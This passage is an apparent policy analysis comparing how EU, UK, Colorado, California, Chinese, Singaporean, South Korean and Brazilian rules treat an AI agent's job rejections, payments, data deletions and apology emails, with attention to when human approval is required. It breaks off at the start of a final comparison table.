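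Leaseurope, a European leasing association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Recruitment software is normally stand-alone. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 14 is in the second section, so the two-person check on face-recognition matches is also delayed. Until Article 14 applies, the job applicant's main protection against a fully automated rejection is Article 22 of the GDPR.

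### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They are Articles 22A to 22D, which form Section 4A, *Automated individual decision-making*.

Article 22A defines a "significant decision" as one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, which is essentially the EU threshold. A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. That makes it harder for a British employer to claim that a recruiter who merely passes on an agent's scores is meaningfully involved. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it.

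The main difference is that EU law prohibits significant decisions made solely by automated means unless an exception applies, while British law generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. Under Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. It also needs a lawful basis, as with any use of personal data, but can't use the new basis of "recognised legitimate interests" for these decisions.

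A British employer with 30 applicants can therefore let its agent reject some of them without showing that automation was necessary. This is simpler for the employer, and an applicant who objects has much the same right to a human review as one in the EU. But an applicant who doesn't object loses the protection of the EU's default, which requires the employer to have a specific justification before automating the decision.

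Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data. Under Article 22B, an organisation that bases a significant decision even partly on such data can fully automate it only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest. This could affect recruitment agents more often than employers expect. A language model usually reads the whole CV, which might include a line explaining that a two-year gap was due to cancer treatment. The employer may find it hard to prove that this line did not influence a rejection.

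Article 22D allows the Secretary of State, a government minister, to specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, and types of decision that do or do not have a similarly significant effect. Parliament has to approve the regulations but doesn't have to pass a new Act. A minister could strengthen protection, for example by providing that a recruiter who sees only a score is not meaningfully involved, or weaken it, for example by providing that rejection at the first stage of recruitment is not significant. EU law leaves such questions largely to regulators and courts, which can take years to answer them.

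The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. It expected agents to increase automated decision-making and stressed that organisations remain responsible for ensuring that the agents they use comply with data protection law. An employer therefore can't excuse an unlawful rejection by blaming the agent. Under the regulator's earlier guidance on AI, which it wrote under the old Article 22, a human reviewer should weigh the recommendation along with other relevant factors, have the authority to go against it, and not apply it as a matter of routine.

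### The four example actions

The table shows how each law would treat the example agent if it acted without human approval.

| Action | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act | UK Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the job applicant | Prohibited unless an exception applies; under the contract or consent exception, the applicant can ask for human intervention | High-risk; from 2 December 2027 people must be able to oversee the system, but needn't approve each rejection | Generally allowed with safeguards, including human intervention on request; stricter for sensitive data |
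| Paying the new supplier €400 | Doesn't apply | Not high-risk | Don't apply |
| Permanently deleting old customer records | Normally doesn't apply | Not high-risk | Normally don't apply |
| Emailing an apology that admits fault | Normally doesn't apply | Not high-risk | Normally don't apply |

Three of the four actions therefore fall largely outside these rules, including the permanent deletion, which is the hardest to undo. The payment isn't a decision that harms a person, even if the supplier is self-employed, but separate European rules on authenticating payments may still require someone to confirm it.

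Other parts of the GDPR do apply to the customer records. The company must delete personal data it no longer needs, so the law may require a deletion that a cautious approval rule would delay. If the agent deletes records the company should have kept, this may be a personal data breach, which the company might have to report to the regulator. In both cases the company is responsible for the result, but the GDPR doesn't require a human to approve the deletion first.

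Article 22 could apply if the agent's apology email also told the customer that the company was cancelling their contract. The cancellation would be a decision with a legal effect on the customer, so if no human had considered it, the company would need one of the three exceptions. None of these laws would require anyone to approve the admission of fault, even though it might cost the company far more.

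## What do US states count as a consequential decision?

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 22, the GDPR's limit on fully automated decisions, but some states have written their own rules. Colorado's statute on "consequential decisions" and California's regulations on "significant decisions" both take effect on 1 January 2027. Both terms refer mainly to decisions about whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical care. The two states differ more on how much software must contribute to a decision before the rules apply.

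### Colorado's change of trigger

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI statute in May 2024. Senate Bill 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, lists the statute's main duties. Developers and deployers had to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and deployers had to manage risks and assess their systems' impact. The legislature replaced the law before it took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new one, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

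The new law covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. Its duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A decision is consequential if it concerns a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven domains:

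- education
- employment, if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship
- renting or buying a home in Colorado
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits.

A price or term, such as an interest rate so high that it amounts to a refusal, also counts if it is likely to seriously limit access. The law firm ZwillGen points out that legal services were on the 2024 list but are not on this one.

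The statute excludes advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation. It also excludes cybersecurity, fraud prevention and routine work such as scheduling and customer service triage. The Uber drivers in the Amsterdam case would probably have had no claim under this law, because it excludes fraud prevention and its employment domain doesn't cover independent contractors.

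Other exemptions narrow the list of domains further. Most health-care organisations are exempt except as employers, and insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law has said the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, which removes much of the last domain on the list.

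Two exclusions matter particularly for agents. The law doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant if nobody configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. The example company's agent would lose this exclusion as soon as someone told it to screen applicants. The law also doesn't cover a tool that only summarises information for human review. A summary stating that an applicant has had four jobs in five years would probably qualify, but one adding that the applicant seems unreliable would not, because that is an inference about the person. Language models often add such remarks without being asked, so an employer can't rely on this exclusion just because it asked for a summary.

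### How much influence is "material"?

In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for when an output's effect on a decision triggers the law. Under Standard 1, an output falls outside the law only if its effect is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, it can fall outside the law if it isn't a "substantial factor", for instance because independent information played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 revived the key phrase of the 2024 Act.

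If a recruiter reads every CV and gives the agent's score a little weight, the score would count under Standard 1 but might not under Standard 2. The Department chose Standard 2 for its October draft. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

The draft also favoured applicants by presuming material influence if the decision-maker saw an output about the person, or used it to screen information, and the decision matched it. The employer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter independently analysed substantial other evidence and had the knowledge and authority to decide differently. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes one of the draft's examples, in which a tool scores employees for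 promotion and the presumption applies even if the manager also interviews every candidate and reads their files.

Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer will agree more often with an accurate tool, so the better the tool, the more decisions the presumption applies to. He is right that agreement alone proves little. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer can do that much more easily than the applicant. The employer could ask recruiters to record a judgement before they see the score, though that would use up some of the time the tool was meant to save. The August notice gave this as an example of rebuttal evidence under Standard 1.

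Crenshaw also argues that the presumption weakens the incentive to have a human review decisions at all. Whether it does will depend on how much evidence the attorney general accepts as a rebuttal.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at the public hearing on 26 October disagreed about cases in which the tool and an independent reviewer reach the same result. The Department adopted final rules on 19 November. Under these rules, an output may count as a material influence if the decision-maker reviews it or uses it to narrow the pool of candidates, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). The law may therefore cover a tool if a manager mostly interviews the candidates it ranks highest, even though the manager makes the final choice.

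### What a rejected applicant can ask for in Colorado

The employer must give notice before using the technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the employer rejects the applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the outcome, must consider primary evidence such as the application itself, and must not default to the system's output. However, the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists factors the adopted rules use to judge what is reasonable, including potential harm, cost of review and availability of qualified staff. A company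 that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence.

This test resembles the expected-cost rule discussed earlier, but the loss must include harm to the applicant, which a company setting its own policy could ignore. The October draft also presumed that review was reasonable when someone suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food or shelter, unless the company could show, for instance, that review could not change the outcome. The GDPR's right to human intervention has no comparable exception for cost.

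A review could also come too late to help a job applicant. The October draft gave companies 45 days to complete one. If the employer took the full 30 days to explain the rejection, an applicant who asked for a review immediately afterward would wait 75 days in total, and someone else would probably have the job by then.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins, if correction is possible. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations.

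### California's test

California's regulations implement its consumer privacy law, so they apply only to businesses that law covers. A business is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

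A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, health care, or employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation. The list includes independent contracting, which Colorado's employment domain omits, but leaves out insurance and public benefits.

The technology must also replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. It does not do so if a human is sufficiently involved, and Taft's *Reminder* (2026) sets out the three conditions for this. The reviewer must:

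- know how to interpret and use the output
- analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

A business must tell people about a covered system before using it and explain on request how the system reached its output. It must also either let them opt out in favour of another process or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

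This last duty doesn't apply to a hiring tool that the business uses solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant in California may therefore have a right to an explanation but no right to a human decision before or after the rejection.

### What employers gain by adding a reviewer

Colorado has "no categorical human-review exception", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The table shows how this affects a company that has 300 applicants and meets one of California's thresholds. It uses the reading of "materially influence" in Colorado's October draft.

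| What the recruiter does | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent rejects applicants alone | Covered | Covered |
| Reads only the agent's top 20 | Covered for the other 280 | Covered |
| Reads all 300 and weighs the score and the application about equally | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Reads all 300 and records a judgement before looking at the score, which changes nothing | Not covered | Probably not covered, if the company can prove it |

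The third row shows the practical difference. A California employer can avoid the rules by having someone genuinely consider each application, even if that person gives the agent's score substantial weight. In Colorado, the employer would still owe the applicant notice, an explanation and possibly a second review. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) observed that the October draft came closer to California's standard, so the gap is smaller than it could have been.

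California's approach gives companies an incentive to involve a human before the decision, when it helps the applicant most. This incentive probably matters mainly to companies with few applicants. At ten minutes per application, reading 30 applications takes five hours, which may be cheaper than complying with the regulations. Reading 10,000 takes more than 1,600 hours, so a company with that many applicants will probably automate and comply. The approach also gives companies a reason to exaggerate how carefully their recruiters read applications, and an applicant who never hears about the tool is unlikely to question such claims.

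Colorado's approach protects applicants whose recruiter relied on the score. But an employer that must send the notices anyway has less reason to pay recruiters to read applications carefully beforehand. To fall outside the law, it must make its recruiters' judgement clearly independent of the tool or stop producing scores.

### Why review usually comes afterwards

Neither state requires a human to approve a rejection before it goes out, partly because both sets of rules extend existing consumer and privacy law, which relies on notices and requests. For example, federal credit law requires a lender that turns someone down to explain why afterwards. Colorado lets lenders use those notices to meet its new disclosure duties if the notices contain enough information.

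Cost is another likely reason. If 15 of 300 rejected applicants ask for a review, the company has to reconsider 15 applications instead of 300. Some of the 285 people who didn't ask may have had good grounds to.

California's opt-out comes closest to requiring human involvement before a decision is made. It lets the affected person choose whether a human is involved, which applicants otherwise cannot do. But a business can offer an appeal instead, and under the hiring exception it doesn't have to offer either.

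Colorado's older Privacy Act has a similar opt-out for people seeking services such as loans or housing, but not for job applicants. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains, companies must honour the opt-out if a decision is solely automated or a human merely reviews the result, but may refuse if a human is more fully involved. SB 26-189 doesn't settle how the two laws interact.

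### Contracts that no one approved

American contract law lets software bind its user to a contract without human approval. Nearly every state, including Colorado and California, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The Act covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step, and it allows two of them to form a contract even if no one knew what they were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

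If the example agent orders €400 of goods from the new supplier, the company therefore can't escape the contract just by showing that nobody approved the order. An internal rule requiring a manager to approve such purchases may not help either, if the supplier had no reason to know about it. Under these laws, the company decides whether to require approval and bears much of the risk if it doesn't.

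### Was Colorado right to narrow its law?

Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed the 2024 Act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies argued its costs would drive firms away from Colorado. NetChoice, a technology trade association, says existing state and federal laws already protect consumers adequately. This is partly right, because discrimination by software remains illegal under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. SB 26-189 preserves that liability and divides it between developers and deployers according to fault.

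EPIC criticises the removal of the safety and testing requirements, the number of exempt industries and the lack of a right for individuals to sue under the Act. The loss of testing seems the most serious. An applicant sees only one rejection, which a human reviewer may find reasonable on its own. If a tool marks down people with career gaps, an impact assessment could detect the pattern across thousands of applications, while individual reviews might never reveal it. Without an assessment, the applicant could still sue for discrimination but would have more trouble finding evidence. However, the 2024 Act's assessments wouldn't have made any particular rejection wait for a human.

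Even the narrower law may not be enforceable straight away. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok models, challenged the 2024 Act in federal court under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. The court then barred the attorney general from enforcing that Act or its replacement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, also rules out later enforcement against violations that occur before that date, so a company that ignores the law in early January might never be penalised. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to file its request, which gives it until about 17 December. The replacement dropped many of the provisions xAI challenged, so some or all of its original claims may be moot.

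The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order that December directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and the department later moved to join xAI's case. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and on 1 December 2026 Barnes & Thornburg still described workplace AI as lacking a uniform federal framework. Six leading AI developers signed a White House accord in September, but it doesn't displace either state's rules. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and concerned with the safety of the developers' models.

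### The four example actions

If the agent rejects the job applicant by itself, the rejection is a consequential decision in Colorado and a significant decision in California, provided the company meets one of California's thresholds. In Colorado, the company would have to give the applicant an explanation and, on request, a human review where commercially reasonable. In California, it would have to give the applicant an explanation, and an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applied. Neither state would require a human to approve the rejection first.

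Neither state's rules cover the €400 payment, because paying a supplier's invoice doesn't decide anyone's access to a job, loan or other listed opportunity. California's rules could apply if the agent were deciding whether to hire a freelancer or how much to pay one.

Permanently deleting old customer records isn't a covered decision either, but it could still break Colorado's law. For at least three years after a consequential decision, deployers must keep the records they need to show compliance. A lender's agent that deleted old loan files could destroy that evidence, and the law doesn't require anyone to check first.

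The apology also falls outside both sets of rules, unless the same email refuses the customer something on the lists, such as a loan. The company would still find it hard to disown the admission of fault by arguing that its software wrote the email.

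## What do China, Singapore, South Korea and Brazil require?

European and American law gives the rejected job applicant considerable protection but has few rules about the example agent's other three actions. China and Singapore have published guidance specifically for AI agents, most of it non-binding, which covers what agents do as well as decisions about people. South Korea and Brazil have binding laws, but they focus mainly on sensitive uses and decisions about individuals.

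### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and two other government bodies jointly issued a set of Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full English translation. Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between:

- decisions reserved exclusively for the user
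- decisions that need the user's authorization
- decisions the agent may take alone.

Users must also keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision on them, and the agent must stay within what the user has authorized.

The three classes resemble approval tiers, which group actions by the rule they share, such as "never act", "ask first" or "act freely". But point 6 doesn't specify which actions belong in each class or who should decide. In its commentary, Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may make payments, delete files or email customers, but doesn't answer. Point 6 appears under a heading about product principles, which suggests that the decision falls mainly to the companies that design agents.

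The middle category is also ambiguous, because authorization can be specific or general. A finance manager who approves the €400 payment has authorized it, but arguably so has one who ticked a box last March allowing all payments up to €500. The agent must stop before each payment if authorization has to be specific, but it may never have to stop if general authorization is enough.

If the agent may act alone, the user's final say can only mean the power to stop or undo the action. The user can do that with a draft email or a scheduled payment, but not once the agent has permanently deleted the customer records. Read strictly, point 6 would therefore keep permanent deletion out of the third class, unless the agent announces the deletion and waits. This is an inference, though, and a company could reasonably argue that it exercised its final say when it set up the agent.

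Point 6 protects only the user. When a company uses an AI agent to reject a job applicant, the company is the user, so the applicant has no final say under this point.

### Sensitive sectors and ordinary uses

Point 11 divides agents by the sector they are used in. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulators decide which uses are allowed, and can apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance, report information, follow platform rules and take part in industry self-regulation.

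These rules cover whether and how an agent may enter a field, so they don't replace the classes in point 6. An agent could pass every test and hospital staff could still be unsure which of its actions need a doctor's approval.

Point 11 doesn't list the sensitive sectors, but another point supports mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, which strongly suggests that those four are included. The Opinions also identify 19 typical uses for agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), but that list is meant to encourage adoption. Most of the example agent's tasks are office work and would probably fall under the lighter approach. Recruitment is harder to classify because it is office work but can seriously affect someone who has no control over the agent.

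### How binding are the Opinions?

Some commentary makes the Opinions sound like a statute. Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements, testing and recalls, but point 11 only tells authorities to take such measures in accordance with existing laws, regulations and standards. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a Chinese legal commentary, uses a nickname that means "new rules on agents" but correctly describes the Opinions as a policy document.

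The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) supports this reading. In it, an official presents the Opinions as a measure for carrying out the government's "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027. The authorities therefore have a reason not to demand approval too often.

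Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create administrative penalties. A regulator therefore couldn't fine a company merely for ignoring point 6, but it could act if the same conduct broke a binding law on data or cybersecurity. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation, so firmer rules may follow.

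### What the later Chinese guidance adds

On 1 July 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued security guidelines for deploying and using agents. It had consulted on them from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. They address both individuals and organisations and cover an agent's whole life, from the initial assessment to its removal (USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* summarises their purpose). MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) says they require a security assessment before anyone uses an agent, but TC260 publishes practice guidelines of this kind as technical guidance, so the assessment is not a legal duty.

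On approval, they mainly leave work to the deployer. PCPD's *人工智能(AI)：個人資料保障模範框架* (2026), the Hong Kong privacy commissioner's guide to protecting personal data when using agents, includes a checklist based on the July guidelines. The checklist calls for the deployer to define high-risk operations in advance and manage them through the agent's safety mechanisms, but doesn't specify which operations are high-risk. It also advises against running an agent with administrator rights and recommends regular backups, which would make a mistaken deletion less serious.

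The commissioner's own advice is more specific, though it applies in Hong Kong and not on the mainland. The commissioner recommends that a human keep final control when an agent's decision could significantly affect someone, including when an operation is high-risk, irreversible or atypical. The examples given are sending personal data to a third party, permanently deleting personal data and changing a system's configuration. The example agent's deletion of customer records matches the second almost exactly.

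TC260's broader *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion piece, the appendix calls for human sign-off on high-risk operations, and for each agent to have its own identity and no more permissions than it needs. The framework isn't mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a Chinese professor of AI law interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described it as a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. If a company let its agent delete records without approval and customers then complained, its failure to follow the framework could count against it.

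Industry bodies have been filling in some of the detail. In June the state news site Xinhuanet, a government-backed research academy and other organisations published a guide that grades agents from L1 to L5. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) reports that the guide calls for human review of high-risk operations generally and, in financial services, of all operations involving funds. But the five levels grade a product's security, not the actions it takes, so a company that buys an L5 agent could still have to decide whether a €400 payment counts as high-risk.

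Lawyers have offered fuller lists. Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, a practitioner's guide to placing approval points, covers all four of the example agent's actions:

- It advises companies not to let an agent complete payments by itself, and suggests that the department making the purchase check each one before finance does.
- Statements about compensation or disputes should go to the legal department before the agent sends them, which would cover the apology.
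- Deleting files needs approval from whoever runs the system and from information security.
- Screening job applicants belongs to a separate class of actions that affect a person's major interests.

The guide is private advice, and it cites Singapore's framework to support its case for approval points. A Chinese company that follows the guide would be relying partly on Singapore's ideas to decide which actions belong in China's categories.

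The same guide distinguishes approval of individual actions from ethics review, for which ten Chinese government departments issued trial measures in March 2026. An ethics review covers whether a company should use an agent for recruitment at all, and how much autonomy to give it. An approval requirement applies later, when the agent is about to reject a particular person. A favourable ethics review therefore doesn't remove the need for approval, though it could make approval a condition.

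### The right to refuse in China's personal information law

The applicant's strongest protection in China is Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, before any of these documents appeared. When software makes a decision with a major influence on a person's rights and interests, the person can demand an explanation and can refuse to accept the decision if it was made solely by automated means. The law is binding, and fines for serious breaches can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

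The law doesn't define "major influence". A recommended national standard from 2020 lists automated screening of job interviewees as an example of a significant effect. Companies that follow it should support human review when someone complains about the result. The standard isn't binding, but it makes it hard for an employer to argue that a rejection is trivial.

Unlike the EU's prohibition, Article 24 affects the outcome only for applicants who object. They can refuse a decision made by software alone, but the article sets no deadline for a new decision and doesn't specify how carefully a human must consider it. A recruiter who glances at the agent's score and confirms it might satisfy the article's wording but would hardly serve its purpose.

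### Singapore's four checkpoints

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos in January 2026. The government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance and stresses that humans remain ultimately accountable. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

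It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, and suggests four kinds:

| Checkpoint | Examples in the framework |
|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in high-risk domains such as health care or law; actions that may trigger liability |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments |
| Atypical | Using a system outside the agent's normal work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median |
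| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user has chosen |

This makes the framework much more concrete than the Chinese Opinions. It lists the example agent's deletion and payment as irreversible actions. It covers the apology on two grounds, because the apology is a communication and an admission of fault may trigger liability.

Applied literally, however, the second row would stop an agent before every email and every payment, even a €3 parking fee, which can hardly be the intent. A company that chose the framework's "agent operates, human approves" degree of autonomy and set a €500 limit could let the €400 payment through, while a company that followed the list of irreversible actions would stop it. Both could claim to follow the framework, because it lists the checkpoints as things that approval "can include".

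Unlike the others, the third kind of checkpoint depends on what is normal for the agent. A €400 payment is normal if the company makes 50 like it every week, but atypical if the supplier is new, the invoice arrived at 3 a.m. or the account is in a country where the company has never bought anything. This checkpoint could catch problems nobody thought to list, but it needs a record of past behaviour, which a newly installed agent doesn't have. Partly to cover such gaps, IMDA recommends denying by default any new kind of action that no approval policy covers, and Fatmi's design does the same.

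The job rejection is harder to classify than the other three actions. The framework doesn't list recruitment among its examples of high-risk domains, but the list isn't exhaustive, and its case study of X0PA calls hiring a high-impact domain. A cautious reader would therefore treat rejection as high-stakes. An applicant couldn't enforce that reading, though, and Singapore's data protection law has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR.

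The framework also suggests that companies check whether approval is working by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whether some reviewers decide very differently from their colleagues. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, as it was for the recruiter in the European example, so companies need to consider these figures together.

### Leaving part of the line to the user

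Singapore's fourth kind of checkpoint accounts for the different levels of risk that people will accept when agents act for them. Suppose two employees at the example company each use the agent to pay suppliers. One wants to approve any payment above €200, and the other only those above €1,000. A €400 payment would then need the first employee's approval but not the second's. The employees differ in how they weigh a small chance of losing €400 against the nuisance of being asked, and neither is mistaken.

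Letting users define checkpoints means accepting that there is no single correct trigger for human approval. Users can then act on their own attitude to risk without persuading the developer or the government.

The framework says that organisations "may" offer users this choice, so each organisation decides whether to offer it. It also places users' boundaries "beyond" those the organisation has set, which most naturally means that users can ask for more approvals than the organisation requires but can't switch off the ones it insists on.

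The larger difficulty is that the user may be accepting risk on other people's behalf. A private individual who lets an agent spend up to €1,000 risks their own money. An employee who sets the same limit risks the company's money, and one who lets the agent reject applicants without review risks other people's careers. A user's tolerance for risk is a good reason to skip approval only when that user would bear the loss. IMDA doesn't state this condition, but its example of an approval limit on purchases fits it well.

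### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It classes an AI system as high-impact if the system could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights, and operates in one of ten listed areas or another that the government adds by decree. The listed areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, public services and the assessment of school pupils. Another covers judgements that significantly affect individual rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening.

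Like the EU's AI Act, the Korean law classifies systems mostly by their purpose. An agent that rejects job applicants by itself is therefore likely to count as high-impact. Paying a supplier €400 wouldn't make an agent high-impact, and deleting customer records or apologising usually wouldn't either.

Article 34 requires an operator of high-impact AI to have humans manage and supervise it. The operator must also manage risks, protect users, explain the system's results as far as technically possible and keep records of its safety measures. The supervision duty doesn't specify which outputs a human must approve or whether they must do so in advance. An employer could supervise its agent by checking a sample of rejections each month, but the Act gives little basis for deciding whether that is enough.

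The duty to arrange human supervision may not even fall on the employer. The Act addresses businesses that develop AI or provide products and services that use it, and treats those who receive the product as users. An employer that only uses a vendor's recruitment agent may therefore count as a user, and the vendor would then have to arrange supervision of decisions made at another company. The Act classes job applicants as "affected persons", separate from operators and users, but gives them no right to have a human approve the decision.

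Companies classify their own systems and can ask the science ministry to confirm the classification. By September 2026 the ministry had received only a little over ten such requests, according to OhmyNews, and it was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI with a target of January 2027. Many companies probably see no urgency, because the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and the maximum is 30 million won, or somewhat under €20,000. The low number could also mean that most companies find the answer obvious. If a company fails to supervise a system, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem and can fine it if it ignores the order.

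South Korea's personal data law may give the applicant more protection. Since March 2024 it has allowed people to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or to ask for an explanation. If the refusal is valid, the company must normally set the decision aside or have a human reconsider it. People cannot refuse a decision based on consent, a specific legal provision or the needs of a contract, and an employer might rely on the contract exception.

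South Korea has no national scheme for agents' identities and permissions comparable to the Chinese guidance, a gap OhmyNews complains about. The country's AI Safety Institute has, however, worked with Singapore on principles for managing agents' risks.

### Brazil's review without a human

Brazil's General Data Protection Law gives people a right to request review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be human. Article 20 includes decisions that profile someone as a worker, consumer or borrower, so it clearly covers an agent's rejection of a job applicant. "Affect their interests" is also broader than the European threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect.

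The omission was deliberate. When Congress passed the law in August 2018, Article 20 provided for review "by a natural person". President Michel Temer removed those words by provisional measure that December, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the new paragraph. He said it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and reduce the supply of credit by interfering with credit-risk analysis. Congress let the veto stand.

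The concern about cost was reasonable, because a lender that refuses 100,000 small loans a month can't cheaply reconsider a large share of them by hand. But the vetoed paragraph had already addressed much of this by leaving the details to the data protection authority, which would have considered a company's nature and size and the volume of its data processing. The authority could have exempted a start-up without also exempting every large bank.

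Automated review can sometimes help. If the agent rejected the applicant because it misread a date and inferred a five-year career gap, correcting the date and running the software again may be enough. Rerunning it won't help if the software systematically marks down people with career gaps, because the second run will do the same. A separate system might detect the pattern, but Article 20 doesn't require one.

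The applicant can also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. If the company withholds this as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. An audit could be more useful to an applicant assessed by a flawed model than a second automated decision.

A pending AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would require human supervision of high-risk systems. The version that the Senate approved in December 2024 would also let people contest such a system's decisions and have a human review them, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of technology. The bill lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the rejected applicant would gain the human reviewer that the 2019 veto removed, though employers could use those qualifications to argue against a review.

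The version of the bill introduced in 2023 also had a rule closer to an approval requirement. It would have required a human to be meaningfully involved and make the final decision when a system's output would have an irreversible or hard-to-reverse effect, or could endanger someone's life or physical safety. None of the binding laws described so far has a general rule based on whether an effect can be reversed. Congress can still change the bill, so the final law may differ from both versions.

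### How the texts sort the four actions

| Action | China | Singapore | South Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
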